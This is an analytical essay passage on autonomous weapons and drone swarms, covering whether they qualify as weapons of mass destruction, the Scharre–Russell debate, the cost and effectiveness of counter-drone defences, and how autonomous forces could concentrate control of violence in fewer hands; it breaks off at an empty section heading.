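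Factories have made piloted drones by the million, and armies have used terminal guidance and small swarms in combat. The remaining claims are extrapolations: that tiny weapons could search for people, that they could be mass-produced for a few hundred dollars each, and that tens of thousands could be launched at once. The launch seems the most plausible, since companies already fly large numbers of drones in light shows. The least certain is that such small weapons could reliably find the right people.

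### Escalation without a threshold

Russell observes that attacks with autonomous weapons could also escalate smoothly from ten casualties to a thousand to a hundred thousand, with "no identifiable calamitous threshold being crossed". At the original example's rate of one death for every ten weapons, those three attacks would take 100, 10,000 and a million weapons. An attacker could choose any number in between, so each attack might be only slightly larger than the one before.

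No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so everyone would recognise the next use as the end of that record, even if the weapon was small and killed few people. Governments can prepare for that moment, threaten a response to it and hold back from causing it. With drones there may be no such moment. If Ukraine's account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is right, a Russian weapon that chose its own target has already killed three people, and the war went on much as before.

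Production can grow gradually in the same way. When Zelensky announced a plan at the end of 2023 to build a million drones in a year, many people doubted that Ukraine could do it. Output is now about ten times that, and no single day stands out as when the war changed.

Older weapons have no clear threshold either. Armies can fire ten artillery shells or a million. On the night of 9 March 1945, American bombers killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo with conventional firebombs, after months of smaller raids on Japanese cities. Autonomous weapons would differ if they could kill on that scale without the hundreds of heavy bombers and thousands of airmen that the raid required.

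The lack of a threshold can also help limit a war. A government that has suffered a small attack can respond with a small one, and neither side has to go from peace to destroying a city. But leaders who intend to stop before the war escalates too far have to choose the stopping point themselves, and their enemies may not know where it is.

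## Whether drone swarms would be weapons of mass destruction

When a weapon has no natural threshold, governments can try to create one in law. One proposal is to class large numbers of autonomous weapons with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Russell, writing in Breaking Defense, has warned that they would be "cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction". Whether the term fits depends on what the weapons already in that class have in common, and physically they share very little.

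### What the 1948 definition requires

In 1948 the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments excluded atomic explosives, radioactive material, and lethal chemical and biological weapons from its work. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), it also excluded future weapons with characteristics "comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or the other listed weapons. Time's *ARMAMENTS* reports that Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, suggested to the commission that a weapon should count as a weapon of mass destruction if it could kill people and wreck property as widely as an earthquake, flood, famine or plague.

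The word "comparable" is hard to apply because the death tolls from the listed weapons vary so much. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 20,000 soldiers and between 70,000 and 126,000 civilians. Chemical weapons killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, but the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed just over a dozen. Zachary Kallenborn complains that poisons such as ricin have typically killed one person at a time, so on a literal reading even a handgun would be comparable. It seems fairer to compare what each weapon can do in a large attack.

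It is also unclear what counts as one weapon. A single atomic bomb can destroy a city, but each small drone may kill one person at most. If we count each drone separately, none would ever qualify. But if we count all the deaths in an attack together, the firebombing of Tokyo in 1945 qualifies too, and the commission left firebombs off its list in 1948. Kallenborn notes that some American government definitions include high explosives, but a class that broad would cover many ordinary bombs. Anyone who wants a narrower class therefore needs a reason to treat thousands of drones as one weapon but not thousands of bombs.

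### The case for the label

Russell considers autonomous weapons to be weapons of mass destruction because an attack with them, unlike the Tokyo raid, would need very few people. "When you have scalable death, you have a weapon of mass destruction," Russell told the Future of Life Institute. On this view, weapons of mass destruction differ from other weapons because they let a handful of people kill a great many without an army.

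Today's drones would not pass that test even if they chose their own targets. In the earlier example, 10,000 weapons killed 1,000 people, but launching them within an hour also took 1,000 people. That is one death per crew member, and soldiers with rifles might kill at least as many. To pass Russell's test, drones would therefore need automatic launching as much as automatic targeting.

Seth Carus, a specialist in weapons of mass destruction, found 20 definitions of the term in use within the American government alone. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for the US Air Force, Kallenborn (2020) asks why governments separate these weapons from others, rather than picking one of the definitions. He finds that governments do so because the weapons can kill on a huge scale, cannot spare civilians, and injure people in unusual ways, such as by disease or radiation.

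Kallenborn's *In Defense of ‘WMD’* (2020) argues that most drone swarms are not weapons of mass destruction, because people can still choose the targets. He makes an exception for armed swarms that move and choose targets by themselves, which he ranks alongside chemical weapons, some biological weapons and possibly the smallest nuclear weapons. Their explosives are ordinary, but a swarm can be large enough to pass any threshold of deaths, and software cannot yet reliably tell soldiers from civilians.

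As a rule of thumb, Kallenborn counts a swarm as a weapon of mass destruction if it has at least 1,000 drones that each carry as much explosive as a hand grenade. That threshold seems low. At the earlier example's rate of one death for every ten weapons, 1,000 drones would kill about 100 people, which is terrible but within the range of an ordinary bombing. Kallenborn accepts that the number is arbitrary and needs better modelling.

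Strictly, a swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. The death toll depends more on how many drones there are than on whether they coordinate, and Kallenborn accepts that other autonomous weapons could qualify as weapons of mass destruction if they can kill on the same scale. But coordination lets mistakes spread. Suppose each of 10,000 drones has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a refugee convoy for a military one. If they judge separately, about 100 will get it wrong. If they all rely on one drone's judgement, the average number of mistakes is the same, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 10,000 will get it wrong.

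Under Kallenborn's moral test, a swarm whose software could distinguish soldiers from civilians would not count as a weapon of mass destruction, even if its owner had told it to attack the civilians. He warns that states might want swarms for genocide, and software that was better at telling people apart would make them more useful for that. Russell's test avoids this problem because it does not depend on whether the software can tell soldiers from civilians.

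Classifying drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction would have a fairly small direct legal effect. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty forbid countries to station weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the ocean floor, but neither defines the term. Both would presumably apply to swarms classified this way, but neither would prohibit launching them from land. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons cover only the weapons they name, so autonomous weapons would need their own treaty.

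Kallenborn hopes the label would also change how governments respond. He cites a 2012 *Washington Post* poll in which 17 per cent of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, rising to 63 per cent if the government used chemical weapons against its people. That reaction followed nearly a century of public horror at gas, so a new label for drones might not have the same effect.

### The comparison with older weapons

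An attacker would need 390,000 drones to match the lowest estimate of deaths at Nagasaki, 39,000, if every ten drones killed one person. At the Ukrainian price of $500 each, the drones would cost $195 million. They would fill 300 shipping containers, at 1,300 drones per container, whereas one aircraft carried the Nagasaki bomb.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Autonomous drones in large numbers |
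|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in one attack | Tens of thousands or more | A few to several thousand | None to potentially millions | Unknown; depends on how many get through |
| Choice of victims | None | Very little; wind carries the agent | Very little; some diseases spread | Possible in principle, with many mistakes |
| Danger afterwards | Radiation, sometimes for years | Hours to weeks | Outbreaks that can outlast the attack | Waiting drones and unexploded charges |
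| Hiding the weapons | Hard, because the material is rare and guarded | Easier | Easier still | Ordinary parts, but a bulky stockpile |
| Tracing the attacker | Few possible suspects | Samples and remains help | Slow; symptoms may take days | Wreckage helps, but many people can buy the parts |
| Material needed | Little, but very hard to make | A great deal for mass killing | Little | Hundreds of thousands of drones to match Nagasaki |

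Drones differ most from the older weapons in the choice of victims and in what they leave behind. An attacker could kill people and keep most of the buildings, which a nuclear bomb does not allow. Sparing most property makes drones less destructive in Lindsay's sense, but it also removes one reason a government might have for not using them.

A large swarm would be much harder to hide during an attack than a chemical or biological agent. Kallenborn points out that people would see and hear it coming, and that some drones would fall and leave evidence. But whoever sent them could be far away. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia found an American computer that is widely available from resellers, so they could not have identified the drone's builder from the parts alone.

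### Choussat's argument

Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, makes the newest case for the label in *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, arguing that mass murderers can skip the hardest part of autonomous warfare. On a battlefield, software has to tell enemies from friends, see through camouflage and deal with armoured vehicles, which is why people still pilot most small drones. If an attacker is willing to kill anyone, the software has to do little more than recognise a human being.

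Small aircraft, drones that find their way through buildings, and software that follows people already exist. Choussat thinks the remaining work is to combine them in one small machine, and that each weapon will cost only thousands of dollars within a few years, if it doesn't already. Cheap swarms would then become available to everyone in perhaps 5, 10 or 15 years.

The argument about recognition is good, and it means that the high error rates that should stop a lawful army from using these weapons would not stop everyone. But Choussat's evidence is mostly about separate parts. The drones that now search buildings typically cost tens of thousands of dollars, and Choussat expects the price to fall because a disposable weapon does not need to return or detect surrender. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it with a finished weapon made in large numbers.

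Russell made a similar argument about a much earlier date in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He writes that all the component technologies existed by 2015 and "would not be difficult to put together". Eleven years later, after several years of a war in which both sides badly wanted better drones, people still choose nearly all the targets. It can take a long time to make a machine small, cheap and reliable all at once, even when every part of it exists.

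Price also affects who could use such weapons. At $3,000 each, the 390,000 drones in the Nagasaki comparison would cost about $1.2 billion. Choussat reports that 75 per cent of some types of drone now fail to reach their targets. If only a quarter arrived, rather than the half assumed earlier, the attacker would need twice as many drones, at a cost of about $2.3 billion.

Choussat and Kallenborn disagree about whether swarms would be useful for deterring attacks. Choussat thinks they would suit a hostile state without nuclear weapons. Chemical weapons are hard to spread over a city, and using them invites massive retaliation while causing limited destruction. A disease may spread back to the country that released it, but a swarm could besiege one city without spreading beyond it.

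Kallenborn expects swarms to make a poor deterrent because a threat has to be reliable and defenders have many ways to stop drones, though how well those defences work is covered in the next section. Choussat's state would have a further problem. Nobody has seen a weapon like this destroy anything, so the state might have to use it before anyone took the threat seriously.

### Scharre's four assumptions

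In December 2017, five weeks after the premiere of *Slaughterbots*, Paul Scharre published a reply to the film. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) reprints the opening, which says that the film "works great" as propaganda but fails as an argument for a ban. Scharre accepted that the technology was feasible. He objected to what the film took for granted about governments and terrorists, and Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes his list of its assumptions:

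- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre called these "questionable, at best" and in some cases "completely fanciful". He conceded that nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, but he compared this to their use of cars against crowds, which is on a much smaller scale than what the film showed.

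Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, all of whom were connected with the Future of Life Institute. They addressed Scharre's criticisms point by point, but their central argument was one Russell had made before, that autonomy by itself lets a few people launch vast numbers of weapons. If they are right, a government that orders small autonomous weapons for ordinary battles can unintentionally build a weapon of mass destruction by acquiring enough of them to attack a city.

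In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (CNAS, 2018), Scharre was writing in February, a few weeks after armed groups had sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against an oil tanker in the Red Sea. He expected more attacks like these, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, and eventually true swarms. But he thought it unlikely that such groups would ever reach a scale that deserved the name "weapons of mass destruction". He also observed that people who agree about what is technically possible can still disagree about how institutions will react to it.

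Nearly nine years later, the assumption about mass production looks half right. Ukraine and Russia make small attack drones by the million, which few people expected in 2017. But these drones are much larger than the ones in the film, most have remote pilots, and neither government built them to kill whole populations. Still, UN investigators found that Russian drone attacks on civilians near the front were part of a coordinated policy. A government can use drones for purposes other than the one it bought them for, as Russell and the others had suggested.

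Scharre was right that defences exist. He said that even chicken wire could stop the drones in the film, and Ukraine now hangs nets over many miles of road. But the attacks in the film could still happen if enough people were somewhere without a defence, and very few offices or universities have nets.

The assumption that terrorists could get military weapons has become more plausible, at least for groups backed by a government. Since November 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that Iran supports, have attacked merchant ships with drones and missiles. But no such group seems to have obtained large numbers of autonomous weapons, and only a few governments have any.

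Scharre's doubts about large coordinated attacks have held up best. Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers in June 2025 is the most ambitious surprise attack with small drones so far. It took more than a year and a half to prepare and used only 117 drones. An attack a thousand times larger would give the authorities many more chances to notice it.

The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. Scharre's forecast was about armed groups, while the reply's argument applies to anyone, including governments. Both can be right if the weapons become capable of mass killing but remain out of most terrorists' reach.

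### Simpler ways to kill

Scharre's remark about cars raises a broader objection, that people who want to kill a crowd already have easier ways to do it. In July 2016 a man drove a lorry through a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. At one death for every ten weapons, an attack with autonomous drones would need 860 of them to kill as many. If each crew of two launched 20 drones, the attack would also need 86 people, any of whom might talk to the police.

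For a small group that wants to kill dozens of people, the objection seems right. But killers do not always choose the easiest weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo pursued chemical, biological and possibly nuclear weapons when it could have used ordinary bombs, and its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway. The case is also somewhat reassuring, because the cult's efforts killed far fewer people than it wanted.

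The objection is weaker against a government that wants to kill thousands of people. It already has artillery and soldiers, but autonomous weapons might let it avoid the damage of shelling and the risk that soldiers refuse to fire. They could also let it attack people in another country without risking its own troops. We can't judge whether a government would find these advantages tempting from the fact that lorries exist.

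A related objection is that no mass attack of the kind in *Slaughterbots* has happened since the film came out. This is evidence against the most alarming forecasts. If the chance of such an attack were 30 per cent a year, the chance of nine years without one would be only 4 per cent. But if the annual chance were 10 per cent, the chance of nine years without an attack would be 39 per cent. The record so far therefore cannot rule out a 10 per cent annual risk of a massacre, which would still be intolerable.

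The quiet years are even less informative than this suggests, because for most of them nobody had the weapon. This supports Russell's argument about risk but weakens the forecast he gave Crowder in December 2017. He guessed that a wartime crash programme like the Manhattan Project would take less than two years to develop a small, mass-produced version. No government is known to have tried exactly that. The closest equivalent is the drone race between Russia and Ukraine, which after more than four years of war has produced millions of cheap drones but only a handful of reported attacks in which software may have chosen the target.

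### Who would be likeliest to use them

Scientific American's *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger* warns that small nations or terrorists with little money or expertise could use swarms in crowded areas. This is realistic for small attacks. The Islamic State group carried out more than 100 drone attacks in a month during the battle for Mosul, but those drones did not coordinate. Kallenborn thinks making drones communicate and act together is a serious technical problem, especially for groups with few engineers. He expects only states with advanced armed forces to build sophisticated autonomous swarms in the near future, although armed groups may manage basic ones later.

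Choussat also thinks the most likely users of drone swarms are states, though not the strongest states. The United States and China will probably have the technology first, but they already have nuclear weapons and would gain only a little from another way to threaten cities. A weaker state with many enemies would gain more. It could also buy designs from Russia or China, and sanctions would do little to stop it because the parts are used in so many ordinary products.

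The numbers support both writers. An attack on the scale of Nagasaki would take hundreds of thousands of drones, large warehouses and years of work that foreign intelligence services might detect. A government could manage that far more easily than a secret group. Breaking Defense points out that although nobody can find everyone who makes a few drones, so few would not amount to a weapon of mass destruction.

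However, a government has more to lose than a terrorist group, because its enemies can attack its capital and army in return, so it may build such weapons and never use them. It could also supply an armed group with drones the group could never have made itself, and deny involvement. The victims would have to prove where the drones came from before they could decide whom to punish.

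## Defences against drones and how far they limit the danger

A government that fears a drone attack can try to stop the drones before they reach their targets, as well as threaten to punish whoever sends them. Scharre objected that *Slaughterbots* was based on the assumption that no defence would work. In the earlier example, a stronger defence cut the deaths from an attack with 10,000 weapons from 1,000 to 100, so the death toll depends heavily on how good the defences are.

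A defence has to find a drone and then cut its radio link, block its path or destroy it. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, prepared for the US Congress in July 2026, concludes that no single system would fully protect a military base and that the best defence combines several.

### Finding the drone

Small drones are hard to detect, and radars can mistake them for birds or swaying trees. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that suitable radars can detect them from about 6 miles (10 kilometres) away. Receivers that pick up the radio signals between a drone and its pilot reach about 2.5 miles, and cameras about 2 miles. Microphones are cheaper, and *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025) describes how Ukraine attached a network of them to mobile phone masts to listen for Shaheds, long-range drones of Iranian design that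 usually fly to fixed coordinates and explode there. Russia launches thousands of Shaheds a month. In December 2026, the state-backed Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reported in *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* that Ukraine's radar coverage was still far from complete.

Even with good sensors, defenders have little time. A Shahed flying at 115 miles an hour covers 6 miles in about three minutes. American soldiers defending bases in the Middle East in 2023 and 2024 had between 30 seconds and two minutes to detect a drone, decide whether it was hostile and shoot it down.

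Air defence crews have misidentified both attacking drones and friendly aircraft. In January 2024 a radar at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, detected an approaching drone, but the crew dismissed it as too far away, too slow or "possibly birds or trash". The drone killed three soldiers. During Iran's attacks in March 2026, Kuwait's air defences mistook three American F-15E fighters for hostile aircraft and shot them down, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*.

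### Jamming, nets and guns

The Congressional Budget Office puts the range of jammers at 1 to 2 miles, and by its figures, equipping one base to detect and jam drones would cost about $13 million. Jamming uses no ammunition and can be very effective, but autonomous weapons would reduce its effectiveness more than that of any other defence because they don't need a radio link.

Defenders can also interfere with a drone's navigation. According to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, by 2025 Russia was launching so many Shaheds that Ukraine relied increasingly on electronic methods that made them less accurate, rather than trying to shoot them all down.

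Nets and shelters protect people and equipment without attacking the drone. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a light mesh structure costs less than $400,000. Such a structure suits an aircraft hangar or bunker better than a large populated area. There are no good figures for how many drones Ukraine's road nets stop. A concrete shelter protects people who have enough warning to reach it.

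Guns are cheap to fire but have a short range, and bullets that miss come down somewhere else. Pettyjohn and Campbell list prices of $80 and $203 for two common types of round. *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War*, a guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, estimates that the United States and its partners fired about 509,500 rounds from defensive guns for about $25 million, or $49 a round. They spent at least $19 billion on missile interceptors in the same period. The comparison exaggerates the advantage of guns, because many of those interceptors were for ballistic missiles, which guns cannot stop. The commentary also doesn't give the number of drones the guns hit.

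### Missiles and interceptor drones

Defensive missiles reach much further than guns, but most are expensive. One US Army brigade, using both guns and interceptors, shot down 93 of about 115 drones (81 per cent) fired at eight bases in the Middle East between October 2023 and February 2024. Its most reliable weapon was the Coyote, a small interceptor that costs about $126,500. The drones usually came one or two at a time, so the brigade never faced a mass attack.

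Ukraine developed interceptor drones because it needed a cheaper defence. They cost about $3,000 to $5,000 each and succeed more than 60 per cent of the time, according to figures from Zelensky in C4ISRNET (2026). *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) reports that by February 2026 they accounted for about a third of the Russian drones destroyed over Ukraine and more than 70 per cent of the Shaheds shot down over Kyiv. One night in March, a crew of two brought down 23 Shaheds, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*.

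Ukraine's overall interception rate rose from 80.2 per cent in December 2025 to 89.9 per cent in March 2026, according to defence ministry figures in Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026). Russia then began to use large numbers of jet-powered Shaheds, around 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of drones Ukraine intercepted fell (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, *A war of drones*, 2026).

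In October, Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of 6,473 Shaheds, or 75 per cent, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). The rate was 89 per cent for ordinary Shaheds but only 66 per cent for jet-powered ones. By late November, the weekly rate for jet-powered Shaheds had recovered to 77 per cent, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026).

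These figures come from a government at war, and nobody outside it can check them fully. But Ukraine published the fall as well as the rise, which makes them more believable. They also cover only drones. Ukraine stopped 8 per cent of Russia's ballistic missiles over September, October and November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

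The United Arab Emirates said it had intercepted 1,342 of the 1,422 drones it detected by 8 March 2026, or 94 per cent, though Breaking Defense (2026) notes that it then became less open about its results. Qatar had stopped only 24 of 39 drones by 3 March, or 62 per cent, according to official figures collected by Reuters (2026).

### Lasers and microwaves

A laser damages a drone by heating it, and can attack only one drone at a time. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the beam has to stay on the drone for tens of seconds. Each shot uses only electricity, but dust, humidity and bad weather weaken the beam. The US Army sent four lasers to the Middle East in 2024, and soldiers found them cumbersome and ineffective. Israel says it has a working laser defence. RUSI's *Iran War Grew UAE–Israel Security Ties* cites reports that Israel supplied a version to the Emirates, but gives no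 interception rate.

High-power microwaves damage a drone's electronics and can disable many drones at once. In a demonstration in August 2025, the American company Epirus disabled all 61 drones it faced, 49 of them with a single pulse. Pettyjohn and Campbell consider microwaves the most promising defence against swarms. However, microwave weapons have a range of only a few kilometres and may damage friendly electronics, and an airbase would need several systems.

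Demonstrations are also a poor guide to combat. The Army brigade in the Middle East tried several prototype defences that had easily beaten imitation drones in American tests, but all failed against real ones. By September 2025 the United States had spent $3.3 billion over ten years on laser and microwave defences without fully deploying any.

### What it costs to stop one drone

A Shahed costs as little as $35,000 to make, according to C4ISRNET. The table compares the prices of defensive weapons with that figure and with the $500 price of a cheap attack drone. The American prices come from Pettyjohn and Campbell.

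| Defensive weapon | Price of one shot | Compared with a $35,000 Shahed | Compared with a $500 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4,187,000 | 120 times | 8,400 times |
| Coyote interceptor | $126,500 | 3.6 times | 250 times |
| Guided rocket | $24,900 | 0.7 times | 50 times |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | About $4,000 | 0.1 times | 8 times |
| 30-millimetre gun round | $203 | 0.006 times | 0.4 times |

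Some shots miss, so the average cost of stopping a drone is the price of one shot divided by the chance that it works. A $4,000 interceptor that succeeds 60 per cent of the time costs about $6,700 per drone stopped, still less than a fifth of the price of a Shahed. A gun that fires 100 rounds at one drone uses about $20,000 of ammunition. The Shahed's price is also uncertain, and UNITED24 Media's estimate of $100,000 would make the comparison better for the defender.

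The cost of defending against drones over a whole campaign depends heavily on the choice of weapon. Iran sent about 2,200 drones at the Emirates before the ceasefire of 8 April, which at $35,000 each would have cost about $77 million. Firing one Patriot missile at each drone would have cost $9.2 billion, while stopping them all with Ukrainian interceptor drones would have cost about $15 million. The Emirates used a mixture of weapons, so the real cost was probably between the two. Kelly Grieco, an expert on air power quoted by Middle East Eye, called the country's interception rate "extraordinary" but the financial toll "enormous".

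An expensive interception can still be worthwhile. Suppose a drone has a 50 per cent chance of destroying an aircraft worth $80 million. Doing nothing costs $40 million on average, so firing a $4.2 million missile makes sense even though the missile costs 120 times as much as the drone. If the target is instead an empty truck worth $50,000, the average loss is $25,000 and firing the missile would be a waste.

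US Navy leaders argued that cost was secondary when ships and sailors were in danger in the Red Sea. The navy used more than $1 billion worth of interceptors against Houthi drones and missiles, and no attack directly damaged an American warship.

A defender can run out of interceptor missiles long before it runs out of money. A Patriot missile fired at a drone is no longer available to stop a ballistic missile, and few other weapons can do that. Park reports in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that American stocks of Patriot missiles had fallen below 1,000 by the summer of 2026. Factories may take years to replace the missiles fired in a few weeks.

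Ukraine's interceptor drones are cheap and plentiful, but they don't stop every attack. The army was receiving almost 950 a day in December 2025, according to CSIS, and at a 60 per cent success rate that many could stop 570 drones. Russia launched an average of about 210 Shaheds a day in October 2026, but a quarter of them got through because Ukraine didn't have enough interceptors suited to the jet-powered ones. FPRI (2025), an American foreign policy institute, argues that the problem goes well beyond cost, because different forces also have to share data and use one another's sensors.

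### Saturation

The percentage of drones that a defence stops can fall sharply as an attack gets bigger. Suppose a base has 20 interceptors ready, each with an 80 per cent chance of stopping a drone. If 10 drones arrive, the base can fire two interceptors at each, and an average of 0.4 drones get through. If 20 arrive, it can fire only one at each, and an average of four get through. If 40 arrive, it has no interceptors left for 20 of them, and an average of 24 get through. That is 60 times as many as in the first attack, from four times as many drones. The earlier formula for expected deaths used the same chance of getting through for attacks of every size, so it may understate how many people the largest ones would kill.

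The US Congressional Budget Office says a large enough attack could overwhelm even the most complete defence it studied. Pettyjohn and Campbell ran a planning exercise about a long war over Taiwan and concluded that China could send more drones than American weapons could stop. They wrote the attacks in advance and invented some of the drones, so the exercise only illustrates the problem.

The Emirates' experience is more encouraging, because a very large attack hardly lowered the share of drones it stopped. The Gulf states recorded 867 drones on 1 March, by far the heaviest day of the first week. By the end of that day the Emirates had stopped 506 of the 541 drones sent at it, or 94 per cent, and over the following week it stopped 95 per cent. But few countries could count on as much help as the region received. Before the war, the United States had sent extra air defences, aircraft carriers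 and 200 fighter aircraft there, as JINSA (2026), an American advocacy institute, points out.

Even a high interception rate may not discourage the attacker. CSIS found that Russia often lost more than 75 per cent of its Shaheds but kept launching them because it was trying to wear down Ukraine's defences.

A defender who cannot stop every drone in the air can try to destroy some before launch. After the United States intensified its bombing of Yemen in March 2025, Houthi drone attacks fell by 55 per cent within a month. This works only if the defender knows where the drones are and is willing to widen the war.

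### A front line, a base and a city

Soldiers at the front face huge numbers of small drones and have to keep moving, so they depend mostly on jammers, nets, shelters and short-range guns. Ukraine neutralised more than 43,000 small front-line drones in October 2026, according to *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026). Russia reportedly plans to build 7.3 million FPV drones this year, or about 600,000 a month, so the 43,000 would be only about 7 per cent of a month's planned output. The official count may miss many drones that soldiers jammed, and Russia may not have used all the drones it built. Still, nothing suggests that Ukraine stops small drones at the front as reliably as it stops Shaheds.

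A base is easier to defend because it stays in one place and its owner controls the land. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a complete defence for a 5-by-5-mile base would cost $74 million to buy and $5 million a year to maintain. Extra soldiers to operate it day and night, if needed, would add $6.6 million a year. Equipping all 824 American military sites at that price would cost about $61 billion. The United States could afford this, although it might have to replace the equipment every four or five years.

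Under ideal conditions, the same equipment could protect a large city, since its interceptors could reach drones over an estimated 557 square miles, an area larger than Kyiv. In practice, a city's buildings block the view of radars and cameras, and a missile fired at a drone could kill the people it was supposed to protect. Weaver warned in 2017 that police cannot simply open fire with lasers or bullets in a crowded street, and that civilian authorities would find a million-dollar system outrageously expensive, even if an army might consider it cheap. Choussat likewise thinks defences can protect particular places but will struggle to cover a whole city.

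Kyiv has had success against Shahed drones, which are about as long as a small car and fly in from far away, so defenders have time to hunt them before they reach the streets. Nobody has tested a city's defences against thousands of tiny weapons searching for people, so Kyiv's success doesn't show that a city could stop such an attack.

### Whether drones have revolutionised war

Even before the full-scale war in Ukraine, some researchers thought defences had made drones less important than their admirers claimed. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) examined the fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and argued that drones had not given attackers a lasting advantage, closed the gap between strong and weak armies, or removed the need for ground troops. They said that drones were vulnerable to attack, that they needed costly equipment and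 trained operators, and that an enemy could defeat them by hiding. They saw drones as the latest stage in a long contest between forces trying to hide and forces trying to find them.

That argument was largely about big drones that fly for many hours, as the same researchers' *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (2022) makes clear. It has held up well for such drones. The Houthis, who have far fewer resources than the United States, shot down at least a dozen Reaper drones over Yemen.

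It fits small drones less well. Their pilots still need training, but a $500 drone is cheap, and an army that buys millions can accept losing most of them. Commanders in Ukraine now attribute most casualties to drones. The idea of a continuing contest fits better. Ukraine gained the advantage with its interceptors in the spring of 2026, Russia regained it with its jets in the summer, and Ukraine was recovering by November.

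Pettyjohn (2024), in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, predicted that drones would not decide who won the war in Ukraine, and so far they haven't. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites a stronger claim by the military analyst Amos Fox, that drones are strategically irrelevant because they cannot take or hold ground. This goes too far, since by the same reasoning artillery would be irrelevant too.

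The war with Iran provided some evidence for both sides of the debate. Park reports that Iranian attacks extensively damaged bases but could not reduce American and allied operations, which suggests that a strong military can keep fighting under heavy drone attack. But stopping the drones and missiles used up interceptors that the United States would need in another war. The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that the country should spend less on tanks, crewed fighters and warships and much more on drones and cheap defences against them.

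The capability argument doesn't depend on drones changing who wins wars. Drones could kill a great many people without deciding the outcome, as chemical weapons did in the First World War.

### Which dangers depend on weak defences

The prediction that a few people could massacre a defended population depends heavily on the defences being weak. If a city could stop 94 per cent of an attack, as the Emirates did, 600 of 10,000 weapons would get through, and on the earlier assumptions about 120 people would die. At Ukraine's October rate of 75 per cent, 2,500 would get through and about 500 people would die. Both death tolls are well below the 1,000 in the original example, but the interception rates are for much larger drones.

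Good defences also make an attack more expensive. To kill the same number of people as in the original example, an attacker facing a defence like the Emirates' would need about eight times as many weapons, which might be too many for an armed group.

Most towns have no way to stop a drone, and the cheapest complete protection in the American estimates is meant for military bases. Air defences also do not protect people from their own government, because it controls the radars and guns. Protesters in a square or an ethnic minority in a city would therefore be in danger even in a country with excellent defences.

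Better defences also don't stop a drone's software from mistaking a farmer for a soldier. Faster and more automatic defences could even make a flash war more likely, if they fire at the wrong aircraft and the other side's weapons fire back. Nobody fired back in Kuwait because the aircraft belonged to an ally.

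## Control of force by fewer people

Soldiers sometimes protect people from their own government by refusing to fire. An army consists of thousands of people who can disobey, and an autonomous force would need far fewer people. The capability argument can leave this out because speed, persistence, accuracy and low cost are properties of weapons. Russell also stresses that a few people could launch a huge attack, but his concern is mainly how many they could kill. The political worry is that a few people could seize a country and keep it, perhaps without killing very many.

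### When soldiers refuse

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at a holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. The group included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so it formally commanded almost all the armed force in the country. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with a crowd of supporters outside. The plotters planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August. Officers of Alpha, the KGB unit assigned to lead the assault, refused to go in, and several army generals held back too. The coup collapsed the next day.

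The plotters already held the posts that control an army, but they failed because those posts gave them authority over people, who could refuse to obey. If anyone with the ministers' command codes could have operated the tanks and guns directly, the plotters would not have needed Alpha's agreement.

A soldier's refusal doesn't always prevent an attack. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general commanding China's 38th Army, refused to lead troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The leadership replaced him and later sent him to prison. In early June Chinese troops, including the 38th Army, shot their way into central Beijing and killed at least hundreds of people.

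A leader can replace one general more easily than a whole chain of command. Suppose a plot fails if any commander it needs refuses, and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is about 11 per cent if the plot needs ten commanders and 64 per cent if it needs only two. Real commanders also watch one another, so one refusal can encourage others, while a rumour that the coup has already won can persuade undecided commanders to join it.

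### Weapons that obey whoever holds the codes

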